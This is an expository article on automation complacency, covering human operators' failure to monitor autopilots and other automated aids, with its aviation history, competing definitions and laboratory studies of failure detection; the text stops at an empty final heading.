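# Automation Complacency as Misuse of Automated Systems

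## How people came to supervise machines, and where the word complacency came from

Automation complacency is a human supervisor's failure to monitor an automated system closely enough to notice a change in its performance in time to act. The term comes from aviation and is used in human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Researchers in that field class complacency as a misuse of automation, meaning that a person relies on a machine more than they should.

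"Automation" covers any device or program that does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. An autopilot is automation, and so is an alarm, because a person could watch the gauge instead. The operator is the person responsible for supervising the device, such as a pilot, controller, driver, or nurse. Monitoring means checking what the device is doing, or the raw information behind it, for signs that something has gone wrong.

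A pilot who flies by hand keeps a steady altitude by reading the altimeter, moving the controls a little and reading it again. Once an autopilot holds the altitude, nothing the pilot does next depends on the altimeter. The only reason to look at it is that the autopilot might have failed, which happens on very few flights. Meanwhile, the radio, the checklists and other traffic need the pilot's immediate attention.

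In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011, a wide-body jet, was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing gear light failed to come on. Air traffic control sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet, and the autopilot flew while the crew investigated. The captain and first officer removed the lamp fitting to check the bulb and had trouble putting it back together. At some point the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft went into a slow descending spiral and hit the ground, and the crew never noticed that they had left their altitude. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA review of automation's effects on cockpit work, lists the cues available to the crew: a full set of instruments, the view outside, an altitude chime that the cockpit voice recorder picked up, and an ambiguous question from a Miami radar operator who had seen the descent on his display.

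A pilot flying by hand could not have given that much attention to a light bulb. These pilots were busy with a real problem and had handed the flying to a device that normally did it well. In most supervisory work, the operator likewise waits for a rare failure while doing other tasks.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave the best-known account of why people supervise machines badly. Her examples came mainly from process plants such as chemical works, with some from the flight deck. She argued that designers who see the operator as unreliable try to remove him, but can do so only for the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which in practice means checking that the automatic system works correctly and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it does not.

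Bainbridge based her case against relying on people to monitor machines on vigilance experiments, in which people look for rare signals on a quiet display. She concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Watching for unlikely abnormalities was therefore "humanly impossible" and had to be left to an automatic alarm, which raised the question of who would notice when the alarm broke. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log of the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

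"Impossible" is too strong, because in vigilance experiments the share of signals people catch falls over time but stays well above zero. The Miami crew's problem also differed from the one in those experiments, because the crew had something else to attend to. Bainbridge also made a claim that bears more directly on complacency, that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively if it has been working acceptably for a long time. She offered no data for this, but it is plausible, and later experimenters set out to test it.

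Even an operator who keeps watching has trouble judging whether the control system is doing its job properly, because the plant's owners installed it to do that job better than he can. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and faster, nobody can check each decision as it makes it. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over from automation is also hard. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the operator's sense of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must step in when the automation fails has no time to do this. Wiener and Curry had already collected cockpit incidents in which the pilot saw the trouble but still acted late, a delay that good monitoring would not have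 prevented. In one, an aircraft on autopilot turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The crew noticed at once, but the aircraft swung through more than 45 degrees before the pilot did anything. In another, the autopilot followed a bend in the landing guidance beam and pitched the nose down when the aircraft was 500 feet above the ground. The pilot was "fully aware of the situation" but did not react until he had very little height left.

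Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Strauch (2017) revisited her paper more than three decades later in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* and concluded that the ironies remained unresolved.

### Reliability, and the failure that gives no warning

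The reliability of an automated system is the share of occasions on which it does its task correctly. Suppose a device that levels an aircraft off at a chosen altitude works 999 times in 1,000, and a pilot uses it four times a flight. The pilot will meet one failure in about 250 flights. On the flights in between, every check finds the device working, so checking seems to the pilot like wasted effort. Raising the reliability makes failures rarer, so checks find a problem even less often, but it does not make the remaining failures less dangerous.

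An automation failure occurs when the automation does its task wrongly or not at all. Some failures are easy to notice. Wiener and Curry describe a Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, that had just left Los Angeles when a safety device shut down the right propeller. The device was meant to do this when an engine lost power, but the engine was healthy and a hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. The crew saw at once that something had happened, but they then shut down the left engine, which was still driving the aircraft, and ditched in the Pacific with loss of life. They either misdiagnosed the problem or acted wrongly, and it is not clear that monitoring the device more closely would have saved them.

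Complacency matters most when a failure is hard to notice. Wiener and Curry mention an altitude preselect, the levelling-off device in the example above, that malfunctioned without the pilots noticing, and the aircraft descended well below its intended altitude. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, recorded a case at the Miami air traffic centre in May 1976 that was worse. The computer that processed the controllers' radar data failed for five minutes. The "display frozen" indicator failed too, and their screens went on showing an apparently normal picture. The controllers could have detected the fault only by comparing the picture with another source, such as a pilot's position report.

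Automation can also hide a fault while working as designed. For example, if a tank springs a leak, a controller that keeps the liquid at a set level opens the inlet valve further to compensate. As the leak grows, the valve keeps opening and the level gauge reads normal, until the valve can open no further and the level drops fast. Bainbridge called this camouflage. She recommended that automatic systems monitor the variables they control for unusual movement, and that they "fail obviously" rather than degrade gracefully, though engineers admire graceful degradation in human performance.

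An operator can look and still miss a failure if what he looks at does not show it. Anyone who calls him complacent for missing it has to know what a reasonable check would have revealed.

### How complacency entered safety work

Accident investigators in the early 1970s used the label "pilot error" for cases like the Miami crash, but some of them were unhappy with it. Barnhart, Billings and colleagues (1975) objected in *A Method for the Study of Human Factors in Aircraft Operations* that the label does not explain why the pilot made the error. This informal group of people from airlines, the pilots' union, manufacturing and NASA proposed to examine what information the person in each incident had, how he judged it, what he decided and how he carried out the decision. They classed a circumstance as an enabling factor if the incident would probably not have happened without it, and as an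 associated factor if it was pertinent but probably not essential. They warned that this classification was a matter of judgement and that finding factors together in old reports could not prove cause.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes, but they were reluctant to tell an agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no enforcement power, to collect the reports and remove the names, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months, and Billings and colleagues already named growing automation as a source of human problems that nobody fully understood.

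ASRS analysts began using complacency as one of the items for coding these reports, and understood it as a kind of self-satisfaction that can lead to poor vigilance. Later authors usually trace the item to that first quarterly report, although the word does not appear in its text. The word does appear in a study that NASA published in the system's sixth quarterly report in 1978. The study also gives an idea of how often analysts used the item.

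The study was about altitude alerts, which sound and light up when an aircraft nears or leaves the altitude its crew has set. Pilots had complained that the signal went off so often on short flights that they stopped attending to it, and that it was the same whether the aircraft was properly approaching its set altitude or wrongly leaving it. NASA's analysts searched 6,511 reports and found 32 separate occurrences involving the alert, all of them altitude deviations. In 20 of these, the crew did not observe the signal or there was none. The analysts coded distraction as an associated factor 13 times, poor crew coordination 11 times and complacency once. An air traffic controller was the first to notice the deviation in 18 cases, and the alert gave the first warning in one.

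That single entry is hard to reconcile with how people in the industry talked. The International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* (1977) include a contribution titled "Complacency – It Kills". In a letter that Wiener and Curry printed, an airline training manager complained that automation had "a tendency to breed inactivity or complacency". He had seen it in good first officers who went back to the older Boeing 707 after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. His airline had doubled their en route training time as a result.

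Earl Wiener, the first author of that review, asked in the title of a 1981 seminar paper whether complacency was a useful term for air safety. He reported that more than half of 100 airline captains called complacency a leading factor in accidents. He also thought the definitions then in use were too vague to be much help, and he called for experiments. *Complacency*, a page by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, attributes to his paper a passage that shows the problem. In that passage, complacency comes from experience, training and knowledge, which ought to prevent accidents, and it makes crews hurry through checklists, neglect their instruments, take shortcuts and show poor judgement. Complacency defined this broadly explains very little, because it covers nearly every kind of bad flying and increases with nearly every kind of good preparation.

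The captains' answers and NASA's count do not strictly contradict each other. The captains were giving an opinion about accidents in general, while the analysts were reading voluntary accounts of altitude deviations, most of them harmless. A pilot reporting his own mistake is more likely to blame a radio call than his own self-satisfaction. The same event can also be labeled either distraction or complacency. The Miami crew were distracted by a lamp, but one could also say they were complacent about the autopilot. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, gives that crash as an example of distraction by another task when describing Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 ASRS incidents from 1986 to 1992. Failure to monitor was the largest problem in those incidents, and task distraction was the most frequent reason for it, ahead of over-reliance on automation.

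As cockpits grew more automated, so did the worry about complacency. Wiener found in later field studies that the new equipment worked as intended and was highly reliable, and that many pilots feared complacency would affect their performance. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* reported that, of 200 ASRS reports chosen because they involved inadequate monitoring, 64 showed a failure to monitor the automation adequately. Most of those 64 concerned the autopilot's mode, which is the task it is performing at a given time. For instance, a crew would try to follow an airway while the autopilot was only holding a compass heading. In 1999 Ken Funk and colleagues ranked complacency among the top five contributing factors in accidents with automated aircraft. The ranking shows how much weight the idea had gained, but not how often pilots had actually stopped checking, because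 accident files seldom record where anybody was looking.

For much of this time, "complacency" still described a frame of mind. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reported one airline's view that the safest crew was a younger pilot at the controls with a senior pilot supervising from the right seat, a pairing thought less likely to develop cockpit complacency. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) later treated automation complacency as interchangeable with overconfidence and, in the same sentence, defined it as no longer supervising and monitoring the automation appropriately. But overconfidence is an attitude, while failing to monitor is behavior. A pilot can be overconfident and still check the altimeter every few seconds. The Miami crew did not check their autopilot, though they may have had no particular opinion of it.

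Wiener had asked for experiments, and in the early 1990s researchers began to run them. They gave people simulated flight tasks, made an automated aid fail at chosen moments, and counted how many of the failures each person caught. Others later tracked where people looked. This work gave complacency a meaning that does not depend on anyone's state of mind. It is a pattern of attention in which a person checks the automated task less often than some standard requires and so misses its failures or catches them late.

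## What automation complacency is, and what it is not

Safety analysts kept using the older definitions of complacency after experimenters had redefined it as a pattern of attention. These definitions differ on what sort of thing complacency is, so an operator can be complacent under one and not under another.

Gawron quotes the ASRS wording, in which complacency is self-satisfaction that "may result in non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of ...". Complacency in this sense is a feeling that accompanies a belief that the system is working, and it may or may not lead the operator to stop watching. The word "unjustified" is hard to apply after a failure, because an analyst who knows that the system failed can easily mistake a false assumption for an unjustified one. A pilot whose altitude device has worked 999 times in 1,000 has good grounds for assuming that it will work again,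 and those grounds are just as good on the occasion when it fails.

Wiener described complacency as a "low index of suspicion", a phrase doctors use about a colleague who does not test for a disease because he does not expect to find it. On this definition, complacency is a belief that trouble is unlikely, and it does not require self-satisfaction. A nervous pilot who is unhappy with his own flying could still be complacent about the autopilot because he does not expect it to fail.

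SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, lists seven things that authors have equated with complacency, including overconfidence, "confidence plus contentment" and loss of situation awareness. The site itself defines complacency as self-satisfaction with one's performance together with unawareness of danger. Its definition does not mention automation.

In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey looked for common features in definitions of complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, summarize the result in three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and the system's performance observably suffers. Complacency is then a behavior with a consequence, and a researcher can check all three parts without knowing what the operator felt or believed,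 provided somebody has set the standard.

Some authors leave the consequence out of their definition and compare the operator's monitoring with an optimal rate. They object that inferring complacency from missed failures is circular, because complacency is supposed to explain those failures. The table applies all four definitions to three imaginary pilots.

| Definition | Complacency is | Feels sure of the autopilot but checks it often | Distrusts the autopilot, is too busy to check it, and misses a failure | Feels sure of the autopilot and rarely checks it, but it never fails |
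|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS wording | a feeling | Possibly | No | Yes, if the assumption is unjustified |
| Wiener | a belief | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parasuraman and Manzey | a behavior with a consequence | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison with an optimal rate | a behavior | No | Yes, unless the standard allows for workload | Yes |

Under a behavioral definition, the busy pilot is complacent, though few people would call him that in ordinary speech, since he distrusts the machine and has too much to do. Researchers who adopt such a definition have to accept that the word no longer implies a smug or careless person, but they gain something they can count. A definition that includes the consequence has a different problem. Under it, the pilot who rarely checks an autopilot that never fails becomes complacent on the day the autopilot breaks, although his behavior has not changed. It seems more sensible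 to define complacency by the monitoring and treat the missed failure as evidence that there was too little of it.

### Failing to monitor and failing to respond

An operator can monitor a system adequately and still respond to a failure too late. Suppose an autopilot that should hold an aircraft at 2,000 feet over flat ground at sea level lets it sink by 500 feet a minute, with no warning. The aircraft will hit the ground in four minutes, and the pilot must begin to recover within three to have a safe margin. One pilot sees the altimeter reading after a minute, puzzles over it, and acts after three and a half minutes. Another is reading a chart, first looks at the altimeter after three and a half minutes, and acts at once. Both act half a minute too late, but only the pilot with the chart failed to monitor. The pilot who puzzled over the reading had the information early enough but did not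 act on it in time, as was also true of the pilot in Wiener and Curry's account whose autopilot pitched the nose down at 500 feet.

A late response counts as a miss when the operator can no longer prevent the harm he was there to prevent. A pilot who looks after two and a half minutes and recovers straight away has therefore been slow but has not missed the failure. Experiments usually involve no real harm, so the experimenter has to choose a cut-off. Merritt and colleagues note that researchers have often measured complacency either as a complete failure to detect the error or as an unacceptably slow response to it. The number of misses therefore depends partly on how long the experimenter waits. Researchers also can't tell from button presses alone whether someone looked late or looked in time and hesitated, so they need to know where each person was looking.

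Even a record of eye movements leaves some doubt about whether a pilot is paying attention. Attention includes thinking as well as looking, and looking is far easier to measure. Merritt and colleagues quote a 2015 study by Casner and Schooler, who found that pilots in the cockpit had an almost "irresistible urge to let one's thoughts drift". A pilot can look at the altimeter while thinking about something else, and an eye tracker would record a check even though he learned nothing from it.

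### What there is to notice

How useful a check is depends on what has changed. If an altitude device fails once to level the aircraft off, the pilot has to be watching at about that moment to catch it in time. A minute earlier, everything would look normal, and several minutes later the aircraft would already be far from its intended altitude. The device may then work perfectly when tested.

A breakdown lasts, so the operator has more chances to notice it. In the Miami radar failure of 1976, a controller had five minutes to find the fault, but the screen appeared normal, so looking at it more often would not have revealed the fault.

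Slow drift is hard to see early on, when it would be easiest to correct. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people rely on machines, mentions the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. An officer who checked the ship's position in the first hour would have found only a small error, and might reasonably have attributed it to the limits of his instruments. To catch drift, an operator has to compare the reading with an independent source or remember earlier readings well enough to notice a trend.

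Automation can also change mode without the operator noticing, and then do exactly what the new mode requires. Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt describe the 1972 Miami L-1011 crash as such a case, in which nothing had broken but somebody had inadvertently bumped the autopilot off. In other cases, the aircraft's behavior doesn't reveal the change at first. If an airway runs straight ahead, an autopilot following the airway and one only holding a compass heading will fly the same path until the airway bends. Before the bend, only the mode display shows the difference.

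How often an operator looks at the instruments is a poor measure of monitoring unless the researcher also records which ones the operator looks at. For example, a pilot might monitor altitude well by checking the altimeter every ten seconds but never read the display that shows the autopilot's mode.

### Trust

Many authors treat complacency as excessive trust. In 1997, for example, Kaber and Endsley listed the problems people have when they supervise machines. According to Gawron, the list included a "vigilance decrement", loss of situation awareness, decay of manual skill, and "human over-trust in computers (complacency)".

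Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and could come to harm. They use a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to separate this attitude from behavior. People form beliefs about automation from experience and from what others tell them. These beliefs shape their trust, and trust shapes their intention to rely on the machine. Whether they do rely on it also depends on their circumstances. A pilot may trust an autopilot and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than flying by hand. Lee and See warn that researchers who define trust as an intention or a behavior will confuse its effects with those of workload and self-confidence.

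Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and it is overtrust when it exceeds that. Complacency does not require overtrust. A pilot who correctly believes that his altitude device works 999 times in 1,000 does not overtrust it, but he may still look at the altimeter too rarely to catch the one failure. Overtrust also does not guarantee complacency, because a pilot who wrongly thinks the device is perfect may still check it if his airline's procedures require it.

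Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether people's trust in automation predicts how they use it. They studied 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,190 flight hours, at an Army laboratory. Each aviator completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, monitoring gauges, handling radio calls, tracking a target and managing resources all at once. The aviators could turn on automation for any task at any time, or accept it when an on-screen prompt offered it after their performance dropped. The automation was 70 percent accurate in half the trials and 90 percent in the other half. The aviators completed a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and another about their trust in this particular system after each trial.

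Aviators who were more trusting in general also reported more trust in the system, but neither measure predicted how much of the time they had the automation on (all p values were above .48), and neither did the automation's accuracy. The type of task did make a difference. Across the 68 trials, the aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25 and gauge monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher.

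With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, and a five-minute trial gives a person little time to learn how far to trust a machine. It also measured use of the automation rather than monitoring. An aviator who had the tracking automation on for a whole trial may have watched it closely or ignored it. The researchers recorded eye movements but left them out of this analysis. So the results weaken the assumption that people who say they trust automation will use it more, but leave open whether such people watch it less. Merritt and colleagues cite some evidence that they do, a 2007 study by Bailey and Scerbo in which people monitored less effectively when they trusted a system more. Trust is probably one of several influences on monitoring, which is a good reason not to make it part of the definition, although Ranes and colleagues write in their introduction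 that too much trust is "also called complacency".

### Automation bias

Automation bias means using an automated aid's output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in work on decision aids. They distinguished two errors it produces: omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's incorrect advice.

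Suppose a doctor uses a program that warns of dangerous drug combinations. The program misses one, and the doctor, seeing no warning, prescribes the drug without reading the list of what the patient already takes. This is an omission error. It also fits the behavioral definition of complacency, because the doctor was responsible for supervising the program, did not check the information behind its output, and so missed its failure. Whether researchers call this bias or complacency depends mainly on whether they are studying the doctor's decision or how the doctor checked the program.

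Suppose the program recommends a full dose of a drug for a patient with failing kidneys, who should have half. If the doctor follows the recommendation without opening the chart, he makes a commission error, and he has again failed to check. But he might open the chart, read the kidney results, and still give the full dose because he assumes the program has taken them into account. He has then looked at everything a careful supervisor would, and his mistake was to give the program's advice more weight than the evidence in front of him. This is automation bias without complacency, at least if complacency means monitoring too little.

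Parasuraman and Manzey argued in their review that complacency and automation bias are overlapping expressions of the same problem, with attention at the center of both. The argument is strong for omission errors. A silent alarm in effect indicates that all is well, and an operator who accepts the silence is relying on that indication without checking it. The argument also covers the doctor who never opened the chart. It works less well for the doctor who did, unless "attention" includes how carefully he thought about what he read. The difference matters in practice because a rule requiring every doctor to open the chart would help only the one who had not looked.

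Authors also use the terms differently. Merritt and colleagues describe an omission error as a failure to act on an accurate signal. That would include a pilot who ignores a genuine alarm because he relies on it too little. Mosier and Skitka's usage distinguishes him from an operator who relies on an alarm that never sounds, and it suits the study of complacency better.

### Vigilance, situation awareness and distraction

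The vigilance decrement is the fall in the share of signals people detect as they spend longer on watch. A security guard who watches a camera feed for intruders may catch fewer of them in his second hour than in his first, even if he never looks away from the screen. This is not automation complacency, because he is not using automation. A pilot who glances at the autopilot display only once every ten minutes from the start of a flight is complacent, but he shows no vigilance decrement, because his monitoring does not get worse with time.

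The two problems also seem to arise in different conditions. The vigilance decrement appears when a person has a single quiet task, while complacency may depend on having other work to do. In the experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993, the automation's reliability affected how well people detected its failures only when they also had manual tasks. In real jobs, both problems can still occur together. An operator alone in a control room at night may check the automation too seldom from the start of his shift, and then miss more of what he looks at as the hours pass.

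Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of what is happening around them that bears on their task. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An operator can lose it without neglecting any machine. Gawron reproduces Endsley's analysis of accidents from 1989 to 1992, including one in which an aircraft ran out of fuel. Endsley attributed the crew's errors to not grasping the significance of the situation and not projecting how much time was left, rather than to failing to perceive something. Checking the autopilot more often would not have corrected either error.

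An operator can also monitor too little and still have an accurate picture of the situation. A pilot who has not looked at the altimeter for 20 minutes may believe that he is at 2,000 feet. If the autopilot is working, he is right, but only by luck, because he would have believed the same thing if it had failed. Complacency concerns what the operator does to find out about the situation, so it is distinct from situation awareness, which is what he knows about it. Monitoring too little is a common cause of a false picture.

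Distraction is harder to separate from complacency, because it is often the reason an operator stops checking. Dismukes and colleagues describe a DC-9 crew who were so preoccupied with an unstable approach that they did not realize the landing gear was still up, and landed without it. This was distraction rather than complacency, because their mistake did not depend on having left a task to a machine.

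The L-1011 crew, distracted by the landing gear light, had left the flying to an autopilot, so they also meet the behavioral definition of complacency. Both labels can apply if "distraction" names the cause and "complacency" describes the monitoring that resulted. Anyone who wants to treat complacency as a separate cause also needs to know how the crew behaved when nothing unusual was happening. If they normally checked the autopilot every half minute and stopped only when the light failed to come on, distraction explains the lapse. But they may have seldom checked it on any flight, in which case the light made an existing habit dangerous. The accident alone cannot settle the question because it shows the crew's behavior on only one night.

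### Complacency potential

Some people may habitually monitor automation too little, a tendency researchers call complacency potential. If so, a questionnaire might identify them before anything goes wrong. A person with this tendency can still monitor well on a given day, for example because he has nothing else to do.

Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman published the first scale for measuring complacency potential in 1993. They collected 100 statements about automation, and four readers who knew the subject cut these to 16. Respondents rated how much they agreed, for example, that automatic landing systems have made air travel safer, or that depositing money at a cash machine feels safer than handing it to a bank teller. The researchers concluded from the answers of 139 undergraduates that the scale measured four things, which they labeled confidence, reliance, trust and safety.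 Several later studies tested whether complacency potential correlates with outcomes such as task performance and error detection. Merritt and colleagues note that many of these studies found a correlation and that most of them used the 1993 scale.

The scale's statements are mostly about whether machines are good and dependable, and a pilot's opinion of cash machines probably reveals little about his scanning habits. A NASA study by Prinzel and colleagues (2001), which Gawron summarizes, raises a further doubt. They split 40 undergraduates at the median score and had them monitor an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. High scorers were worse at monitoring the automation, as expected, but they were also worse at tracking. If they had been neglecting the automation to concentrate on their manual tasks, they should have tracked at least as well as low scorers.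 Scores on the scale also correlated at .71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, and at .60 with proneness to boredom. High scorers may therefore have been inattentive in general. Prinzel and colleagues took their results as evidence that personality affects who becomes complacent. That could still be true, but the trait involved may have little to do with automation.

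Merritt and colleagues gave 475 people recruited online 12 of the 1993 scale's 16 items, because the original publication did not print the other four. The answers fitted poorly with both the original four-part structure and the assumption that the scale measures a single thing, which many of its users had made.

The same survey included ten new statements about using and monitoring automation. Many described situations where a person has a lot to do, because the researchers expected that nearly everyone would otherwise promise to monitor frequently. The answers fell into two groups, one about using automation to lighten a heavy workload and the other about monitoring, with statements such as "It's not usually necessary to pay much attention to automation when it is running". The two groups were almost unrelated (r = .14), so people's enthusiasm for using automation poorly predicted their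 views on monitoring it. The monitoring score was also nearly unrelated to the 1993 scale (r = .05).

Merritt and colleagues asked the same people to imagine being very busy and estimate how often they would check the automation in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot in a full passenger jet. When the researchers controlled for the 1993 scale, only the monitoring statements predicted these estimates (B = −0.42). The monitoring statements still predicted them (B = −0.38) when the researchers also controlled for general trust in machines, expectations of automation and liking for multitasking.

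The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this result. The results section links higher monitoring scores to less complacency, while the discussion links them to less willingness to monitor. The discussion is probably right, since people who agree that automation needs little attention would likely say they would check it less.

That agreement is also a weakness of the evidence, because someone who has just said that automation needs little attention is likely to say, a few minutes later, that he would not give it much. The survey shows that people answer questions about monitoring consistently, and that questions about trusting or using automation measure something different. It does not show that the scale can identify the pilot or driver who will miss a failure. Most respondents knew automation from everyday devices such as in-car navigation, and the survey did not measure their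 actual monitoring. Merritt and colleagues recommended testing the scale on professionals in safety-critical jobs, using eye tracking or measuring how long people take to notice that an aid has failed.

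## How attention moves away from an automated task

An early attempt to produce complacency in a laboratory mostly failed. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. The students had to find any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which they could do only by comparing labels. They also had to report any label whose altitude had changed to three Xs, which was easy to see.

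Half the students had a computer aid that alerted them to conflicts (aircraft at the same altitude). Thackray and Touchstone told these students that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that catching those was an important part of their task. It missed two for each student, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end. The students with the aid caught 35 of these 40 conflicts, and the students without it caught 36 of the same 40. Students with the aid were slower to find the first of the two, taking 28.2 seconds on average against 14.1 seconds for the others. For the conflict near the end, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

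The gap closed because the students without the aid became slower. The times of the students with the aid barely changed, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the first miss taught them to stop relying on it. Searching for conflicts unaided seems to have tired the other students, since their average time for all such events rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. Perhaps the students with the aid became more watchful after the first miss, and this offset their tiredness. They may also have been less tired because the aid had done much of their searching.

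Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students took their role as a backup seriously. The task may also have helped, because students with the aid still had to scan every label for Xs. This kept them looking at the place where a missed conflict would appear, and they had no other work to do.

### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had forty people run a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The operators had two tasks to do by hand, using a joystick to keep a drifting target in the center of a window and switching pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. A program did the third task, watching four engine gauges and correcting any that went out of range.

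Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described what appears to be the first of the paper's two experiments, with 24 people. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. Usually the program detected this, a red light came on, and the program reset the gauge within four seconds. When the program failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the operator had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the gauge went back to normal on its own. The experimenters told participants that the program was not completely reliable, and instructed them to supervise it and to focus on the two manual tasks.

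The groups differed in how reliable the program was and in whether its reliability changed.

| Condition | Malfunctions the program caught, out of 16 in each ten minutes | Failures left for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 (56%) | 7 |
| Variable | 14 and 9 in alternate periods | 2 and 7 in alternate periods |

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the lower figure as 52 percent, but nine out of 16 is 56.

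Operators caught 33 percent of the program's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 percent when it varied. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but did in every later period. In the second experiment, operators had only the gauges to supervise, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the program's reliability varied.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that constant reliability would be worse. They took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if its behavior doesn't change. The results fit this prediction, although the experimenters did not directly measure anyone's view of the program.

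The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations for why operators in the variable condition caught more failures. These operators did not have more failures to practice on, because they met an average of 4.5 in ten minutes, halfway between the two and seven in the constant conditions. Their reaction times were similar to everyone else's, so they were not catching more by responding more slowly and carefully. They also did as well as the others at tracking and fuel management, so they did not seem to be neglecting the manual tasks to watch the gauges. The evidence for this last point is weaker, because fuel scores in another experiment in the 1992 report varied so much between people that an apparent benefit from automation was not statistically significant, and a modest decline could have gone undetected in the same way.

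The instruction to focus on the manual tasks might explain why people watched the gauges so little, but it can't explain why the groups differed, because every group received it.

For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the program off, which left the operators with a malfunction about every 38 seconds. Those who had worked with constant reliability then caught more malfunctions than before, but they still did worse than the others. If they had been ignoring the gauges because failures were too rare to be worth the effort, they now had a strong reason to check them, though a person who misses most of the failures may not realize how many there are.

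The effect of complacency depends on the program as well as the operator. Suppose the 33 and 82 percent rates apply at both levels of reliability. If the program catches 14 of 16 malfunctions and the operator catches 33 percent of the rest, together they catch about 14.7. They catch about the same number if the program catches only nine and the operator catches 82 percent of the rest. In this example, the operator's complacency cancels out the whole advantage of the better program.

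### How far the result extends

Even the better program missed one malfunction in eight, and no airline would accept an autopilot that unreliable. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the people who also had the manual tasks to do detected the failure, and fewer detected it when it came late in the session. Similarly, De Waard and colleagues (1999) found that about half of the drivers on a simulated automated highway took over when the system failed in an emergency.

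An experiment with a single failure is more realistic, but it records only whether each person detected that one failure. If 10 of 20 people detect it, for example, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. These studies show that people often miss a rare failure, but not precisely how often.

The 1993 experiments did not test professionals, whose experience might have protected them from complacency. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) tested pilots qualified to fly on instruments, who caught fewer engine faults with an automated warning system than without one. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a scheme in which pilots would share decisions about keeping aircraft apart. An aid that predicted conflicts helped the controllers when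 it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to catch it than they were without the aid.

The 1993 experiment showed that people monitor one kind of automation worse than another, but they might also have missed many gauge changes while doing all three tasks by hand. The controllers, by contrast, missed a conflict that they would have been more likely to find without help.

Researchers disagree about how much the level of reliability matters. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues found, to their surprise, no difference between the groups with constant high and constant low reliability. May and colleagues (1993) and Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found that people caught a smaller share of failures when the automation was more reliable. The later results are probably the better guide, because the 1992 experiment divided only 24 people among all its conditions and could have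 missed a real difference. However, more reliable automation also makes failures rarer, and people miss a larger share of rare signals even when no machine is helping them, so the later results do not show that people missed more failures because they trusted the machine.

Researchers also disagree about the first failure a person encounters. Some have found that people handle it much worse than later failures, presumably because they have not yet seen the automation go wrong. Others have found little difference. Thackray and Touchstone's results do not clearly support a first-failure effect, because the students who had the aid took almost as long to find the second conflict as the first. The effect is difficult to test because each person has only one first failure, and it usually comes early, when he is also less practiced and less tired. Real operators may never see a second failure of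 the same device, so their response to the first matters most in practice.

### Looking less, and looking without noticing

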